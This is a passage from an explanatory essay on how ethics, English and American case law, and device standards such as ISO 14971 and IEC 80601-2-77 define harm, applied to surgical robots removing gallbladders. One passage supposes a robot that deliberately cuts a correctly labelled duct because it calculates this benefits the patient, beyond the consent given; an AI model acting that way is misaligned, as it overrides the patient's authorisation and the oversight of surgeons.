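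Fourth, there must be a proportionate reason for the harm, such as an infected gallbladder. Nikolic cites the philosopher Alison McIntyre, who argues that the justification comes mainly from this condition and that the distinction between intending and foreseeing harm cannot justify as much as people have claimed. She seems to be right about surgery.

The doctrine of double effect works much better for unintended injury. A surgeon foresees that a few of her patients will have a damaged bile duct, but she doesn't want this, and the damage contributes nothing to the cure. A robot that strictly followed the doctrine could therefore accept a small risk of cutting the common bile duct, but it could not make the planned incision, because that injury is intended.

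### A part for the sake of the whole

The principle of totality applies more directly to the incision. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas argued that a part of the body exists for the sake of the whole, so a surgeon may remove a diseased limb that threatens the rest. In 1953 Pope Pius XII set out three conditions for removing an organ: keeping it must seriously threaten the body, only removal can avoid the danger, and the expected good must make up for the loss. The organ itself did not have to be diseased; for example, he accepted that surgeons could remove healthy testicles to slow prostate cancer.

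Removing an infected gallbladder meets all three conditions if drugs alone would not be enough. Removing a gallbladder because of gallstones that cause no symptoms usually fails the first. The incision also meets the conditions, because it damages healthy skin temporarily so that something dangerous can be removed. The principle of totality can justify an injury used as a means, since the only test is what the injury does for the body as a whole.

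It is less clear what belongs to "the whole" in the principle of totality. Some people with body integrity identity disorder feel that a healthy limb is not part of them and ask surgeons to remove it. *Elective Impairment Minus Elective Disability* quotes the critic W. J. Smith, who says doctors must refuse these amputations "no matter how earnestly requested". He compares the patient to someone who wrongly believes his appendix is cancerous, a comparison the article rejects. If the whole means a working body, amputation damages it without any benefit, but the loss might be worthwhile if the whole includes the patient's peace of mind. Anyone who gave this principle to a machine would first have to decide what the whole includes.

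### The kidney donor

In 1954 surgeons in Boston took a healthy kidney from Ronald Herrick and transplanted it into his identical twin, Richard, who was dying of kidney failure. Living donors have had the same kind of operation ever since. The donor gets no medical benefit from the operation, which requires an anaesthetic, leaves a wound, carries a small risk of death and removes a working organ.

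The principle of totality does not justify taking a kidney from a living donor, because the donor's body would be better off with both. Some Catholic writers tried to extend the principle by treating humanity as the whole and each person as a part. Pius XII rightly rejected this. If people were related to humanity as organs are to a body, a surgeon could take a kidney from an unwilling stranger. The Jesuit theologian Gerald Kelly instead defended donation as an act of charity. Other theologians added that a donor has to keep a functioning body, though not necessarily every part of it, so a surgeon may take one kidney but never both.

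Under the doctrine of double effect, some of a living kidney donor's injuries are side effects and others are means. Her reduced kidney function is a side effect, because the transplant would work just as well if she could grow a replacement overnight. But the surgeon has to cut her open and remove the kidney to help the recipient, so those injuries are means. Whether the doctrine permits the operation therefore depends on how finely one describes the injury. The fourth condition also requires weighing one person's loss against another person's gain, and the doctrine includes no method for doing that.

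Nikolic's account also fits kidney donation poorly. He argues that medicine never offers a harmless option, because the alternative to a harmful treatment is usually the harm of an untreated disease. That is true for a patient with an infected gallbladder, but a kidney donor has a nearly harmless option, which is not to donate. Nikolic answers critics who object to trading harms by pointing out that the injured person is normally the one who benefits. A donor is injured for someone else's benefit, so the justification has to come from elsewhere, and the obvious candidate is the donor's wish to help.

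Doctors and ethicists disagree about how far that wish can justify an injury. Edmund Pellegrino and David Thomasma, as Nikolic describes their view, held that a patient's good includes her own idea of what is good for her as well as her medical good. A woman who saves her brother may gain more by her own idea of the good than she loses medically. *The Application Matters* describes a stricter view from Lynn Jansen, who thinks that doctors should reject anything that harms a patient's medical well-being, even if it improves her well-being overall. Taken strictly, that would rule out living donation. *Do not harm*, a defence of doctors who refuse on grounds of conscience, also ties the duty not to harm to the patient's health, but allows stronger moral considerations to override that duty. This fits better with what transplant surgeons do.

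*Ethical issues relating to renal transplantation from prediabetic living donor* considers people whose blood sugar is already too high and who offer a kidney to a relative. It argues that doctors should protect such donors from harming themselves, even if they are willing, and suggests that the recipient could stay on dialysis until a healthier donor is available.

A competent operation is the best baseline for gallbladder surgery, but it also misses a loss in living donation. By that baseline, a donor whose surgery goes perfectly has suffered no harm, although she has one kidney fewer than if she had stayed at home. When surgeons decide whether to operate, they should therefore compare the operation with no operation and with other treatments. Once they have started, they should compare their work with a competent operation. A robot that only carries out a plan needs the second comparison,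 but one that recommends surgery needs both.

### How gallbladder surgeons made their own rule

Due care requires a surgeon to be competent, but it does not specify what she should check before she cuts. Gallbladder surgeons had to work this out in the 1990s, when they switched from open to keyhole surgery and bile duct injuries became more common. In 1995 the American surgeon Steven Strasberg and two colleagues analysed these injuries and described the critical view of safety, which sets three conditions a surgeon must meet before cutting anything.

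The conditions guard against mistaking the common bile duct for the cystic duct. Surgeons had often identified the cystic duct by following the gallbladder down to where it narrows into a tube. In a badly inflamed patient, the common bile duct can be stuck to the side of the gallbladder, so that the two together look like a gallbladder narrowing into its cystic duct. A surgeon who relies on that shape will then confidently cut the wrong duct. Clearing the hepatocystic triangle removes the fat and scar tissue that could hide another duct. Lifting the lower part of the gallbladder off the liver lets her see behind the structures that enter the gallbladder, and checking that there are exactly two shows whether there is another she hasn't accounted for.

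The rule also usefully places the burden of proof on the decision to cut. The surgeon must positively identify what she is about to divide before she goes ahead, even if she has noticed no danger. A second surgeon can check her judgement from a photograph, but could not check a claim that she was careful.

Sometimes inflammation makes the view impossible to achieve. The surgeon can then inject dye and X-ray the bile ducts, ask a colleague for help, switch to an open operation, remove only part of the gallbladder, or drain it and stop. Each option has drawbacks. Leaving part of the gallbladder behind, for example, can lead to a bile leak or more stones. But they mean she doesn't have to guess, and a robot would need the same options when its own checks fail.

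The evidence that the critical view prevents injuries is weaker than the view's reputation suggests. Serious bile duct injuries happen in only a few of every thousand operations, so a randomised trial would need more than 20,000 patients to show that the view cut the rate from four in a thousand to two. Nobody has run such a trial. Surgeons rely instead on reports from hospitals that adopted the view and had few injuries, but those hospitals may have had more careful surgeons or easier patients. Reviewers who watch recordings of operations also often find that the view was incomplete even though the surgeon had recorded it as achieved.

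The best argument for the rule is therefore anatomical. If the surgeon really has cleared the area and sees only two structures going into the gallbladder, she is very unlikely to be looking at the common bile duct. The argument does not cover damage she does while clearing the tissue, or heat damage from a cautery tool, so a robot could injure the patient in the process of meeting all three conditions.

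### What current guidance asks of surgeons

Official guidance mostly restates due care. The World Medical Association, which represents national medical associations, tells doctors in the 2022 revision of its International Code of Medical Ethics to prevent or minimise harm and to seek a positive balance between the intended benefit and any potential harm. Since 2020, the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, has required them to discuss with the patient the benefits, risks of harm and uncertainties of each option, including doing nothing. Neither text sets a limit on acceptable risk. That decision is left to the doctor and the patient, so the guidance gives engineers no threshold to program into a robot.

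Guidance on robots has concentrated on the people who use them, which is enough as long as the surgeon chooses every cut. The Royal College of Surgeons of England's 2023 guide to good practice in robotic-assisted surgery, for example, deals largely with training surgeons and monitoring their results.

Researchers have begun to describe how duties might change when a robot makes some of those choices. In *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), surgeons and researchers at King's College London expect AI systems to take on some surgical actions, while surgeons supervise, make high-level decisions and remain in charge of the procedure. In a commentary on the article, Russell Taylor of Johns Hopkins University says that human-robot teams need clear communication of clinicians' intentions and patient-specific models that keep the robot within protective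 boundaries. In a gallbladder removal, someone would first have to make sure that the boundary was drawn around the common bile duct and not another duct, and the boundary would then have to follow the duct as the tissue moved.

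## When does the law treat a surgeon's cut as an injury?

Under English criminal law, a surgeon wounds the patient with the first incision of a gallbladder removal. A wound is a break through the whole skin, so a one-centimetre keyhole cut counts but a graze does not. In the House of Lords case *Regina -v- Brown (Anthony)* (1993), which concerned injuries during consensual sex, Lord Templeman also defined two grades of "bodily harm". Actual bodily harm is any hurt that interferes with someone's health or comfort and is more than "transient and trifling". Grievous bodily harm is really serious harm, which presumably includes the loss of an organ. In both definitions "harm" means injury, because it does not depend on whether the person ends up better or worse off.

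The Offences Against the Person Act 1861 makes it a crime to wound people unlawfully, and a more serious crime to do so intending to cause grievous bodily harm. A surgeon who removes a gallbladder plainly intends to remove it, so she would face the more serious charge if the operation were unlawful. Lord Templeman said that surgery involves "intentional violence" but is a lawful activity. Judges have worked out case by case what makes it lawful.

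### Why consent is not enough

The Court of Appeal's *Attorney General's Reference No 6 of 1980* (1981) arose from a street fight in which two teenagers had agreed to settle an argument with their fists. One of them got a bleeding nose and bruises. The court decided that his agreement to fight was no defence, because people should not cause each other actual bodily harm "for no good reason". It said this did not cast doubt on "reasonable surgical interference", which the public interest justified, but it did not explain what makes surgery reasonable.

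In 1993 the House of Lords applied the same rule to men who had injured willing partners for sexual pleasure, and upheld their convictions. Lord Mustill, one of the two dissenting judges, thought that a surgeon's immunity required consent but that consent could not explain it, because surgeons cut far deeper than anyone can normally legally consent to. He concluded that proper medical treatment is "in a category of its own".

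The Court of Appeal considered the limits of that category in *BM, R v* (2018). A tattooist in Wolverhampton had removed one customer's ear and another's nipple, and split a third customer's tongue, all without anaesthetic. The prosecution accepted that the customers had consented. A plastic surgeon who looked at photographs of the ear removal thought the tattooist had done it "quite well", apart from the stitching. The tattooist argued that his work was an extension of piercing, and that his customers had a right to decide about their own bodies.

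The judges ruled before the trial that consent gave the tattooist no defence. They described his work as "a series of medical procedures performed for no medical reason", and held that elective surgery is reasonable only if a qualified person carries it out. Doctors work under rules that protect patients from infection and botched operations, and a surgeon asked for something extreme will consider whether the patient is mentally ill. The tattooist's customers had none of this protection. It made no difference that his cuts were clean, because the defence "could not turn on the quality of the work".

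Together, the cases require consent, a medical purpose and a qualified practitioner. The medical purpose is the least clear. Serjeants' Inn Chambers' *Medical Treatment*, a guide for lawyers, points out that purely cosmetic surgery has no therapeutic purpose, yet the law seems always to have accepted it. Walker's *R v BM*, a critical article on the tattooist's case, notes that once judges class body modification as medical, its practitioners can rely only on the exception for medicine.

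A medical qualification does not protect a surgeon who has no good reason to operate. In *Reeves v. The Queen* (2013), the High Court of Australia considered the case of a surgeon who had removed a patient's vulva in an unnecessary operation. A jury had convicted him of causing grievous bodily harm with intent. One question on appeal was whether he had to explain the "nature and extent" of the operation to her or only its "nature". Prosecutors are very unlikely to bring such a charge against a surgeon for removing a gallbladder, even one whose stones cause no symptoms, as long as the surgeon honestly thought the operation would help.

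A lie about qualifications can also invalidate the patient's consent. The Court of Appeal's *Mohammad Alazawi v R* (2026) concerned a man who circumcised Muslim boys in their homes. English law allows people without medical training to perform religious circumcisions, but he had told parents that he was a doctor. The defence accepted that where parents had relied on this lie, their consent was invalid and the circumcision was a wounding. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 5 Interactive key cases* describes a similar case, in which someone was convicted after falsely claiming to be qualified and causing serious harm with Botox injections.

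### A skilful operation can still be a battery

Patients can also sue for battery, the civil wrong of touching someone without permission. In *Mohr v. Williams*, decided by the Minnesota Supreme Court in 1905, a woman had agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon examined her left ear properly for the first time and found it in worse condition. Her family doctor, who was present, agreed with the diagnosis. The surgeon operated on the left ear instead, removing part of the eardrum and scraping away diseased bone.

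The court accepted that the surgeon had operated skilfully and that the operation was generally beneficial, although the patient claimed that it had damaged her hearing. It still held that operating without her consent would be a battery, even if he meant well, made no mistake and left her no worse off. A patient who agrees to an operation authorises the surgeon to operate "to the extent of the consent given, but no further". The jury had awarded her $14,322.50, but the trial judge thought this excessive and ordered a new trial. The Supreme Court agreed, and said that the amount should depend on how badly the operation had injured her, taking into account its benefits and the surgeon's good faith.

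The patient in the New York Court of Appeals' *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital* (1914) had been even clearer about what she wanted. Doctors had found a lump, and she agreed to let them examine it while she was under ether. She said she told several staff that there must be no operation. The surgeons removed a tumour anyway. She then developed gangrene in her left arm and lost some of her fingers. Her witnesses blamed the gangrene on the operation. The doctors disputed her account, but the court had to assume it was true for the appeal.

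The court said that this wrong was "not merely negligence", because every adult of sound mind has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body". The only exception it gave was an emergency in which the patient is unconscious and the surgeon cannot wait for consent. The patient still lost her case because she had sued the hospital. The court considered the surgeons responsible, since they were independent professionals whom the hospital had only procured for her.

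Neither court asked whether the patient needed the operation. A robot that tracked only its patients' health could not detect that an operation was a battery.

### How negligence differs

Negligence concerns how well a doctor treated a patient who had consented. The English test comes from Bolam, a 1957 case about a man who broke bones during electric shock treatment without a muscle relaxant. *Deciding what alternative treatments are reasonable*, from Mental Capacity Law and Policy, gives the test as whether the doctor followed "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical opinion". The doctor need not show that most colleagues would have done the same. In Bolitho, a 1997 case, the House of Lords added that the opinion must have a logical basis, so a judge can occasionally reject a practice that respectable experts defend.

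Suppose a surgeon looks for the cystic duct by following the gallbladder down to where it narrows, doesn't achieve the critical view of safety, and cuts the common bile duct by mistake. Under Bolam, she could call as witnesses other surgeons who identify the duct the same way. Under Bolitho, the patient's lawyer could reply that it makes no sense to rely on this method when the patient is badly inflamed, because it is known to fail in such cases. Her position would be much stronger if she had checked the anatomy with dye and an X-ray, even without the critical view.

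Doctors once had the same freedom to decide which risks to mention. The UK Supreme Court changed that in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). According to Legal Action Group's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, a pregnant woman faced a 9–10% risk of a serious complication during birth. Her doctor did not tell her, because most women who heard about the risk chose a caesarean, which the doctor thought was not in their interests. The complication happened, and the mother sued.

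The UK Supreme Court held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of any material risk and any reasonable alternative treatment. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. The judges gave the example of an Australian woman who was already blind in one eye, so a risk to the other eye mattered much more to her than it would to most people. They did not want to leave disclosure to the Bolam test because doctors may disagree about what to tell patients simply because they differ in how much they respect patients, and medical science cannot settle that kind of disagreement.

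The court also said that whether a risk is material depends on more than its percentage. It depends on the nature of the risk, its effect on the patient's life, how much she wants the benefit, and the alternatives. A gallbladder patient with mild symptoms, who could easily wait, might well decide differently if she knew about the small risk of a bile duct injury. A doctor cannot meet the duty by overwhelming the patient with technical details or "routinely demanding her signature on a consent form". Software therefore could not meet it by printing a list of every complication above some threshold.

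Doctors still decide which alternatives are reasonable. In the UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a cardiologist had not discussed anti-inflammatory drugs with a patient with chest pains because she did not think they were appropriate for him. The court held that the Bolam test, as qualified by Bolitho, applied to that judgement. But Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023) explains that once a doctor has identified several reasonable treatments, she cannot mention only the one she prefers.

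### One cut duct, four legal results

The same damage to the common bile duct can therefore have different legal consequences. In each case below, an instrument cuts the duct during a gallbladder removal and a surgeon repairs it. The last column gives the baseline a court would use to work out compensation.

| What happened | Likely result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The patient had agreed only to an inspection with a camera, and there was no emergency | Battery | No operation, allowing for any benefit |
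| She had agreed to the removal, but the surgeon cut without any defensible check of the anatomy | Negligent surgery | A competent operation |
| The surgeon was careful but had not mentioned the risk, and the patient would have refused if she had known | Negligent disclosure | What she would have chosen |
| She knew the risk, and a careful surgeon met highly unusual anatomy | Accepted complication | None, because nobody is liable |

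A camera in the abdomen would record much the same damage in all four cases. To tell them apart, a court needs to know what the patient had agreed to, what she knew, and what the surgeon checked before cutting. A robot's log would need to include or link to this information before anyone could use the log to decide whether the cut was a legal wrong.

If a surgeon carelessly cuts a patient's bile duct and then repairs it, the patient can claim in negligence for the difference between her actual recovery and a normal one, even if the operation cured her gallstones.

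Failures to warn are harder to fit into this scheme. In Chester v Afshar (House of Lords, 2004), a surgeon had not warned his patient of a 1–2% risk of a seriously bad result, which then occurred. She could show that she would not have had the operation that day, but not that she would never have had it, and the risk would have been the same later. A narrow majority awarded her damages anyway, largely because the duty to warn would otherwise have had no practical force for patients like her. The dissenting judges thought that the failure to warn had not increased the danger she faced, which is a reasonable objection if compensation is meant to depend on harm.

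### How far consent extends when software chooses the cut

An autonomous robot would sometimes need to depart from its plan, as surgeons do. In the ear case, the Minnesota Supreme Court said that a surgeon may extend an authorised operation to deal with an unexpected condition discovered during it, if leaving the condition untreated would endanger the patient's life or health. The left ear did not qualify, because the surgeon had found the disease in a separate examination and the evidence did not establish that it was urgent.

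Under this rule, a robot removing a gallbladder could clip an artery that started to bleed, even if no plan mentioned it. The cancerous growth that the hypothetical robot Jasmine missed is a harder case. If Jasmine had noticed it, removing it immediately would have spared the patient a second operation. But waiting a few weeks might have done her little harm, and she might have wanted to discuss the options first. The safer course for a robot would be to record the growth, alert the surgeon and leave it alone unless waiting was dangerous. The robot would need separate criteria for what is urgent and what is merely convenient to do while the patient is asleep.

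Hospitals can settle some of these questions in advance. Surgeons commonly ask gallbladder patients to consent to a possible switch from keyhole to open surgery, and the consent forms often cover other procedures that become necessary. If a robot replans as the tissue moves, the patient could not approve each cut, but she could approve the goal, a list of fallback procedures and a list of things the robot must not do without asking someone.

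Software also makes it harder to distinguish battery from negligence. The surgeon in the ear case knew which ear he was cutting. A surgeon who mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct is trying to do what the patient agreed to, so courts would normally treat the error as a question of negligence. A robot that mislabels the duct resembles the mistaken surgeon. A robot that labels the duct correctly but cuts it anyway, because it calculates that removing it would benefit the patient, is much closer to the surgeon who operated on the wrong ear, and whoever allowed it to make such choices could face a claim for battery. To distinguish these cases, the log would need to record how the software had labelled the structure at the moment it cut.

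Patients may also care whether a surgeon or software chooses the cuts. Under the Montgomery test, a surgeon should tell the patient that software will choose them if a reasonable patient would attach significance to it, and at present many probably would. If doctors would also regard an operation under a surgeon's direct control as reasonable, McCulloch implies that she should offer that as an alternative. A patient who wasn't told these things would most naturally sue for negligence. Falsely assuring the patient that a surgeon would make every cut is more serious, and the patient's lawyer might compare it with the circumciser's claim to be a doctor. The comparison is imperfect if a qualified surgeon supervised throughout, because the patient would still have had much of the protection that medical regulation provides.

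### A competent surgeon or a competent machine?

Once a patient has consented, a court needs a standard for judging the robot's work, and the circumcision case shows how much the choice of standard matters. The trial judge let the jury hear a consultant surgeon explain how to perform a circumcision safely. The Court of Appeal thought this unfair because the law did not require the defendant to work like a surgeon. The jury should have heard evidence from "a competent and careful non-medical circumciser" and asked how far the defendant had departed from what such a person would have done. The court still upheld his convictions. Some rested on his lie about being a doctor, and these stood regardless of how he had worked because the parents' consent was invalid. The others rested on his methods, and these stood only because he had injected the boys with anaesthetic, which no competent circumciser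 without medical training would have done.

A robot's maker would have only a weak analogy for arguing that courts should compare robots with other robots. People without medical training may lawfully perform religious circumcisions but not remove gallbladders, and the ruling against the tattooist ties reasonable surgery to a qualified person. A patient who agrees to surgery by machine has not obviously agreed to a lower standard.

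Comparing robots only with each other would also be bad for patients while the technology is young. If every robot on the market misidentified inflamed ducts more often than surgeons do, each would meet the standard of a competent robot while injuring patients a surgeon would not have injured. Courts would make this worse if they applied the Bolam test literally and treated a thousand copies of one program as a responsible body of practitioners. The copies would all cut in the same place because they run the same program, so they should count as only one opinion.

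The performance of a competent surgeon is therefore the better minimum standard. It may be too low later, because a robot that performed as well as a surgeon could still make errors that a better robot would have avoided. Courts already expect surgeons to keep up as methods improve, and could treat machines the same way. Claims against makers involve a different standard. Under British product liability law, a product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect, so the maker's advertising and warnings can affect the result.

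### Surgeon, hospital and maker

With today's robots, the surgeon at the console chooses the cuts and is legally responsible for them, much as she would be with hand-held instruments. The hospital is usually liable for the negligence of staff it employs, and is directly liable for poor training or maintenance. The maker is liable if the robot is defective or its warnings are inadequate. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Washington State held that the maker of the da Vinci robot had to warn the hospital that bought it, as well as the surgeon who used it, about its dangers. Hospitals decide which surgeons may use a robot, and they need to know the risks to do that properly.

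Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation*, argue that these divisions will blur as robots become more autonomous, because the surgeon, the support staff and the robot will share the work. They are particularly concerned about accidents caused by interactions between parts that different people control. For example, a hospital might install a new camera that renders colours slightly differently, and software that relies on colour might then mistake one duct for another, so that the wrong duct is cut. If the camera, the software and the supervising surgeon each met a reasonable standard, the patient could have no obvious person to sue.

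Blaming the supervising surgeon would often be unfair, even though she is the easiest person to sue. If the robot closes its scissors within a second of choosing where to cut, she has little chance to stop it. Her negligence would more plausibly lie in an earlier decision, such as using the robot on a badly inflamed patient or ignoring a warning that the robot could not identify the anatomy. Hospitals would struggle to reuse the argument that succeeded in the New York case, where the court excused the hospital because its surgeons were professionals exercising their own judgement. Software is not a licensed professional, the hospital chose to install it, and later courts largely abandoned the rule even for surgeons.

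Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues propose an impact assessment for developers, a standard system for reporting accidents, and a set of contract terms called Robo-Terms. They model Robo-Terms on Incoterms, which exporters and importers use to set who bears the risk at each stage of a shipment. A similar contract for surgery could make the manufacturer responsible for identifying tissue and the hospital responsible for the camera. This would reduce disputes between the companies and the hospital, but it could not take away the rights of a patient who had not signed the contract.

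European law is starting to make it easier for patients to claim against the maker. A 2024 EU directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim for a defect without proving that anyone was careless. Courts may presume a defect where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, provided the claimant shows that one is likely. Even if a court presumed a defect, a patient whose bile duct was cut would still need evidence that a software fault probably caused the cut, since careful surgeons sometimes cut the same duct. A separate law, the EU AI Act, regulates AI systems themselves. Patients in the United States have already sued over AI navigation software that surgeons used during operations.

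## How do safety standards for medical devices define harm?

Before selling a surgical robot, the manufacturer has to consider harms such as a cut bile duct, and usually does so by following ISO 14971, an international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The 2019 edition counts any "injury or damage to the health of people" as harm, along with damage to property or the environment. Earlier wording referred to "physical injury". According to Matrix Requirements' *What are the 3 main changes in the new ISO 14971 version?*, the committee deleted "physical", and manufacturers should now also consider data breaches and weak computer security.

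This definition does not compare the patient's condition with how she was before surgery or how she would have been otherwise. If a robot cuts the common bile duct and a surgeon repairs it, the cut is a harm even if the patient ends up better off than she was with her gallstones. A torn liver artery is a harm even if her aorta would have burst that evening. "Harm" in ISO 14971 is therefore much closer to injury, in the sense of damage to the body, than to being worse off.

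### Why a planned incision counts as harm

Read literally, the definition covers every incision. ISO's guidance on applying the standard, which India adopted unchanged as *Medical Devices* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2023), includes an example scale with three levels of severity. The worst level covers "death or loss of function or structure", which would include losing a gallbladder. The highest of the three probability levels is for things that happen often or always. Gallbladder removal always causes that loss, so even a perfect operation would get the same severity and probability ratings as a device that regularly killed people.

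Manufacturers avoid this absurd result partly by stating an intended use, which describes the condition the device treats, its patients and users, the tissue it touches, the setting and how it works. If a robot's intended use includes cutting through the cystic duct, doing so is normal operation, but cutting through the common bile duct is not. The intended use separates intended from unintended injury, but it does not make the planned cuts harmless. The guidance notes that a device can expose people to danger even when it has no fault, as with a defibrillator's shock, the heat that seals a wound, or a scalpel's blade.

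The planned cuts are justified by their benefit. Since 2019, ISO 14971 has defined benefit as a good effect on someone's health, on the management of patients or on public health. Manufacturers may not count business advantages. If a risk exceeds a manufacturer's own limits and there is no practicable way to reduce it further, the manufacturer can carry out a benefit-risk analysis. For example, high-frequency surgical devices pass a current through the patient to cut or seal tissue, and can cause burns if the return electrode is badly attached. The guidance concludes that the benefit of these devices outweighs the remaining risk of burns. For cochlear implants, which have to work inside the head for decades, it accepts that the benefit may or may not outweigh the remaining risk.

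This is close to the due care that ethicists expect of surgeons. It also reintroduces a baseline, because the manufacturer has to consider whether patients could get the same benefit from another device or treatment with less risk. Under ISO 14971, manufacturers thus identify harm without any comparison and use comparisons only to judge whether the risk of harm is acceptable. This order is sensible because a cut duct stays in the manufacturer's records whatever baseline is chosen, although the choice can affect whether the manufacturer may sell a robot that occasionally cuts one.

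A device can also cause harm by failing to act. The guidance gives the example of a pacemaker that stops because its battery runs out early, and a robot that froze while a vessel was bleeding would be a similar case. The case of the hypothetical robot Jasmine, which missed a cancerous growth, is less clear. If the manufacturer had described Jasmine only as a machine for removing a particular organ, it could argue that looking for growths was not one of the robot's functions. But manufacturers also have to consider misuse that results from predictable human behaviour. If surgeons were likely to stop looking for growths because they assumed the robot would find them, the manufacturer should have considered what would happen if it missed one.

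### How a hazard leads to harm

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a sharp edge, electricity or a moving part. A hazardous situation occurs when people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. For example, surgical scissors are a hazard even when they are on a tray. They create a hazardous situation when their blades are around the wrong duct, and harm occurs when the blades close and cut it. Severity is how bad the harm could be, and risk combines that severity with the probability of the harm.

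In an example from the Bureau of Indian Standards text, one hazardous situation, exposure to a live wire inside a medical device, can lead to three harms with very different probabilities. A person is exposed if the insulation cracks (probability 0.01) and falls off (0.1), somebody switches the device on (0.1), and somebody removes the cover (0.1). Multiplying these gives a one in 100,000 chance of exposure. Once exposed, the person has a 0.1 chance of an uncomfortable shock, a 0.01 chance of a burn, and a 0.001 chance of death.

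In surgery, one harm often causes the next. A cut vessel leads to blood loss, which can lead to organ failure and then death. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers, points out that every link in such a chain meets ISO 14971's definition of harm and has its own probability, so each is a separate risk. It thinks most manufacturers do not examine these chains in enough detail and that their risk estimates are therefore incomplete and wrong. It also insists that manufacturers need a doctor to work out the later links. An engineer may be able to estimate how often a robot's arm will jerk, but not how often a bile leak is fatal.

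### One chain near the bile duct

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robot's instrument jumps unexpectedly in two of every 1,000 gallbladder removals. One in ten of those jumps happens close to the common bile duct, and in half of these the automatic stop reacts too late. The chance that the duct is in the path of an uncontrolled blade is then 0.002 × 0.1 × 0.5, or one in 10,000. The table shows what could happen next, with severity and probability levels taken from five-level example scales in the ISO guidance.

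| Harm | Probability once the duct is exposed | Probability per operation | Severity | Probability level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in the common bile duct | 0.5 | 1 in 20,000 | Serious (needs medical or surgical treatment) | Occasional |
| Bile leak that needs a second operation | 0.2 | 1 in 50,000 | Serious | Occasional |
| Permanent damage to the duct | 0.05 | 1 in 200,000 | Critical (permanent or irreversible) | Remote |
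| Death | 0.005 | 1 in 2,000,000 | Catastrophic | Improbable |

Suppose also that the manufacturer's policy is to accept a catastrophic harm only if it is improbable, and a serious or critical harm only if it is remote or rarer. An analyst who rated only the risk of death would approve this robot, but one who rated the cut would return it to the engineers for redesign. If they improved the automatic stop so that it reacted too late only one time in twenty, the probability of a cut would fall to one in 200,000 and the design would pass.

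An analyst can also make the opposite mistake by combining the severity of death with the probability of a cut. That would overstate the risk of death a hundredfold and might keep a useful robot out of hospitals. Rating every link separately is safest. The ISO guidance supports this, since it warns that outcomes other than the most severe and the most likely can also matter.

How an analyst divides up the causes can also change the result. If the instrument could jump for ten equally likely reasons, and each had its own row, every row would show a one in 200,000 chance of a cut duct. All ten rows would pass, although the patient's overall chance of a cut duct would still be one in 20,000. The guidance addresses this later, when the manufacturer evaluates the device's overall risk. It suggests combining the probabilities with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a harm back to its possible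 causes.

The first number in the calculation is hard to justify for software. Engineers can measure how often a worn cable fails, but a programming error stays hidden until a particular combination of inputs triggers it, and that combination then causes the same failure every time. The guidance lists software failure among the events whose probability is difficult to estimate, and allows manufacturers to treat an unknown probability as 1 as a precaution. If the instrument jumped in every operation, one patient in 40 would have a cut duct and one in 4,000 would die. That risk would be unacceptable under any sensible policy, so the manufacturer would need a safeguard that worked however often the software failed, such as a separate circuit that cuts power to the arm.

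Such a circuit would not help if the software misidentified the common bile duct as the cystic duct, because the arm would move exactly as commanded. A manufacturer that analysed unintended motion thoroughly could still overlook misidentification, a familiar cause of bile duct injuries.

Manufacturers are supposed to reduce risks first by making the design itself safe where they can, then by adding protective measures, and only then by relying on warnings and training. The guidance's examples of safe design include rounding sharp edges and using weak, slow motors. Surgeons need sharp scissors, so surgical robots depend heavily on protective measures. These measures can create new risks. For example, an automatic stop that reacts to every doubtful movement could leave an instrument motionless while the patient bleeds.

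### What the standard for surgical robots adds

ISO 14971 applies to all medical devices, including simple ones such as wound dressings. IEC 80601-2-77, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2019 and amended in 2023, applies specifically to surgical robots. It adds to IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment, and uses ISO 14971's risk management process. The IEC charges for the full text, but the introduction to IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2023) is free. *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* (Chinzei, 2019), by the engineer who led the working group, explains the main requirements as they stood in the draft.

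The standard calls these machines "robotically assisted surgical equipment". Regulators had objected to the word "robot" because it implied that the machine was performing the operation. The working group agreed that the equipment "only assists the surgeon", who keeps some level of control or supervision. Under this wording, the surgeon also decides which cuts count as treatment.

Manufacturers have to ensure basic safety and essential performance. In IEC 60601-1, basic safety means that the equipment does not create an unacceptable risk through physical hazards such as electric shock, heat or crushing, either in normal use or after a single fault. Essential performance means clinical functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. A robot's arm falling on the patient is a failure of basic safety, while scissors that keep moving after the surgeon's hand has stopped are probably a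 failure of essential performance.

Chinzei describes two kinds of essential performance for surgical robots. There must be no unacceptable risk if the surgeon loses some of the information needed to operate, for example because the camera image freezes, or if control of the instruments' movement deteriorates. Both requirements depend on what counts as an "unacceptable" risk, which the manufacturer defines in its own policy under ISO 14971.

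Other requirements are more concrete, and many exist because the robot works inside a person. Factory standards have traditionally kept people away from robots, which is impossible in surgery. The general standard accepts an operator's constant attention as protection against being trapped by moving parts, but a surgeon watching the camera image cannot also watch the robot's arms outside the patient. IEC 80601-2-77 therefore allows an assistant or nurse to watch the arms instead.

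Manufacturers also have to consider how devices affect one another. For example, current from a high-frequency cutting instrument can leak into another part of the robot, and a sterile drape can make the robot overheat. Manufacturers must test whether instruments stay firmly attached to the arm. PMDA's *IEC 80601-2-77 Ed.1*, a summary from Japan's device regulator, likewise lists movement control and the risks of using several devices together as the main additions.

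According to Chinzei, the standard has no test methods for accuracy or repeatability, and no requirements specific to image guidance or to robots with some autonomy. The manufacturer therefore has to decide how far an instrument may stray from its path and how to measure the deviation. A two-millimetre error could cut the common bile duct, though the same error may not matter in open space.

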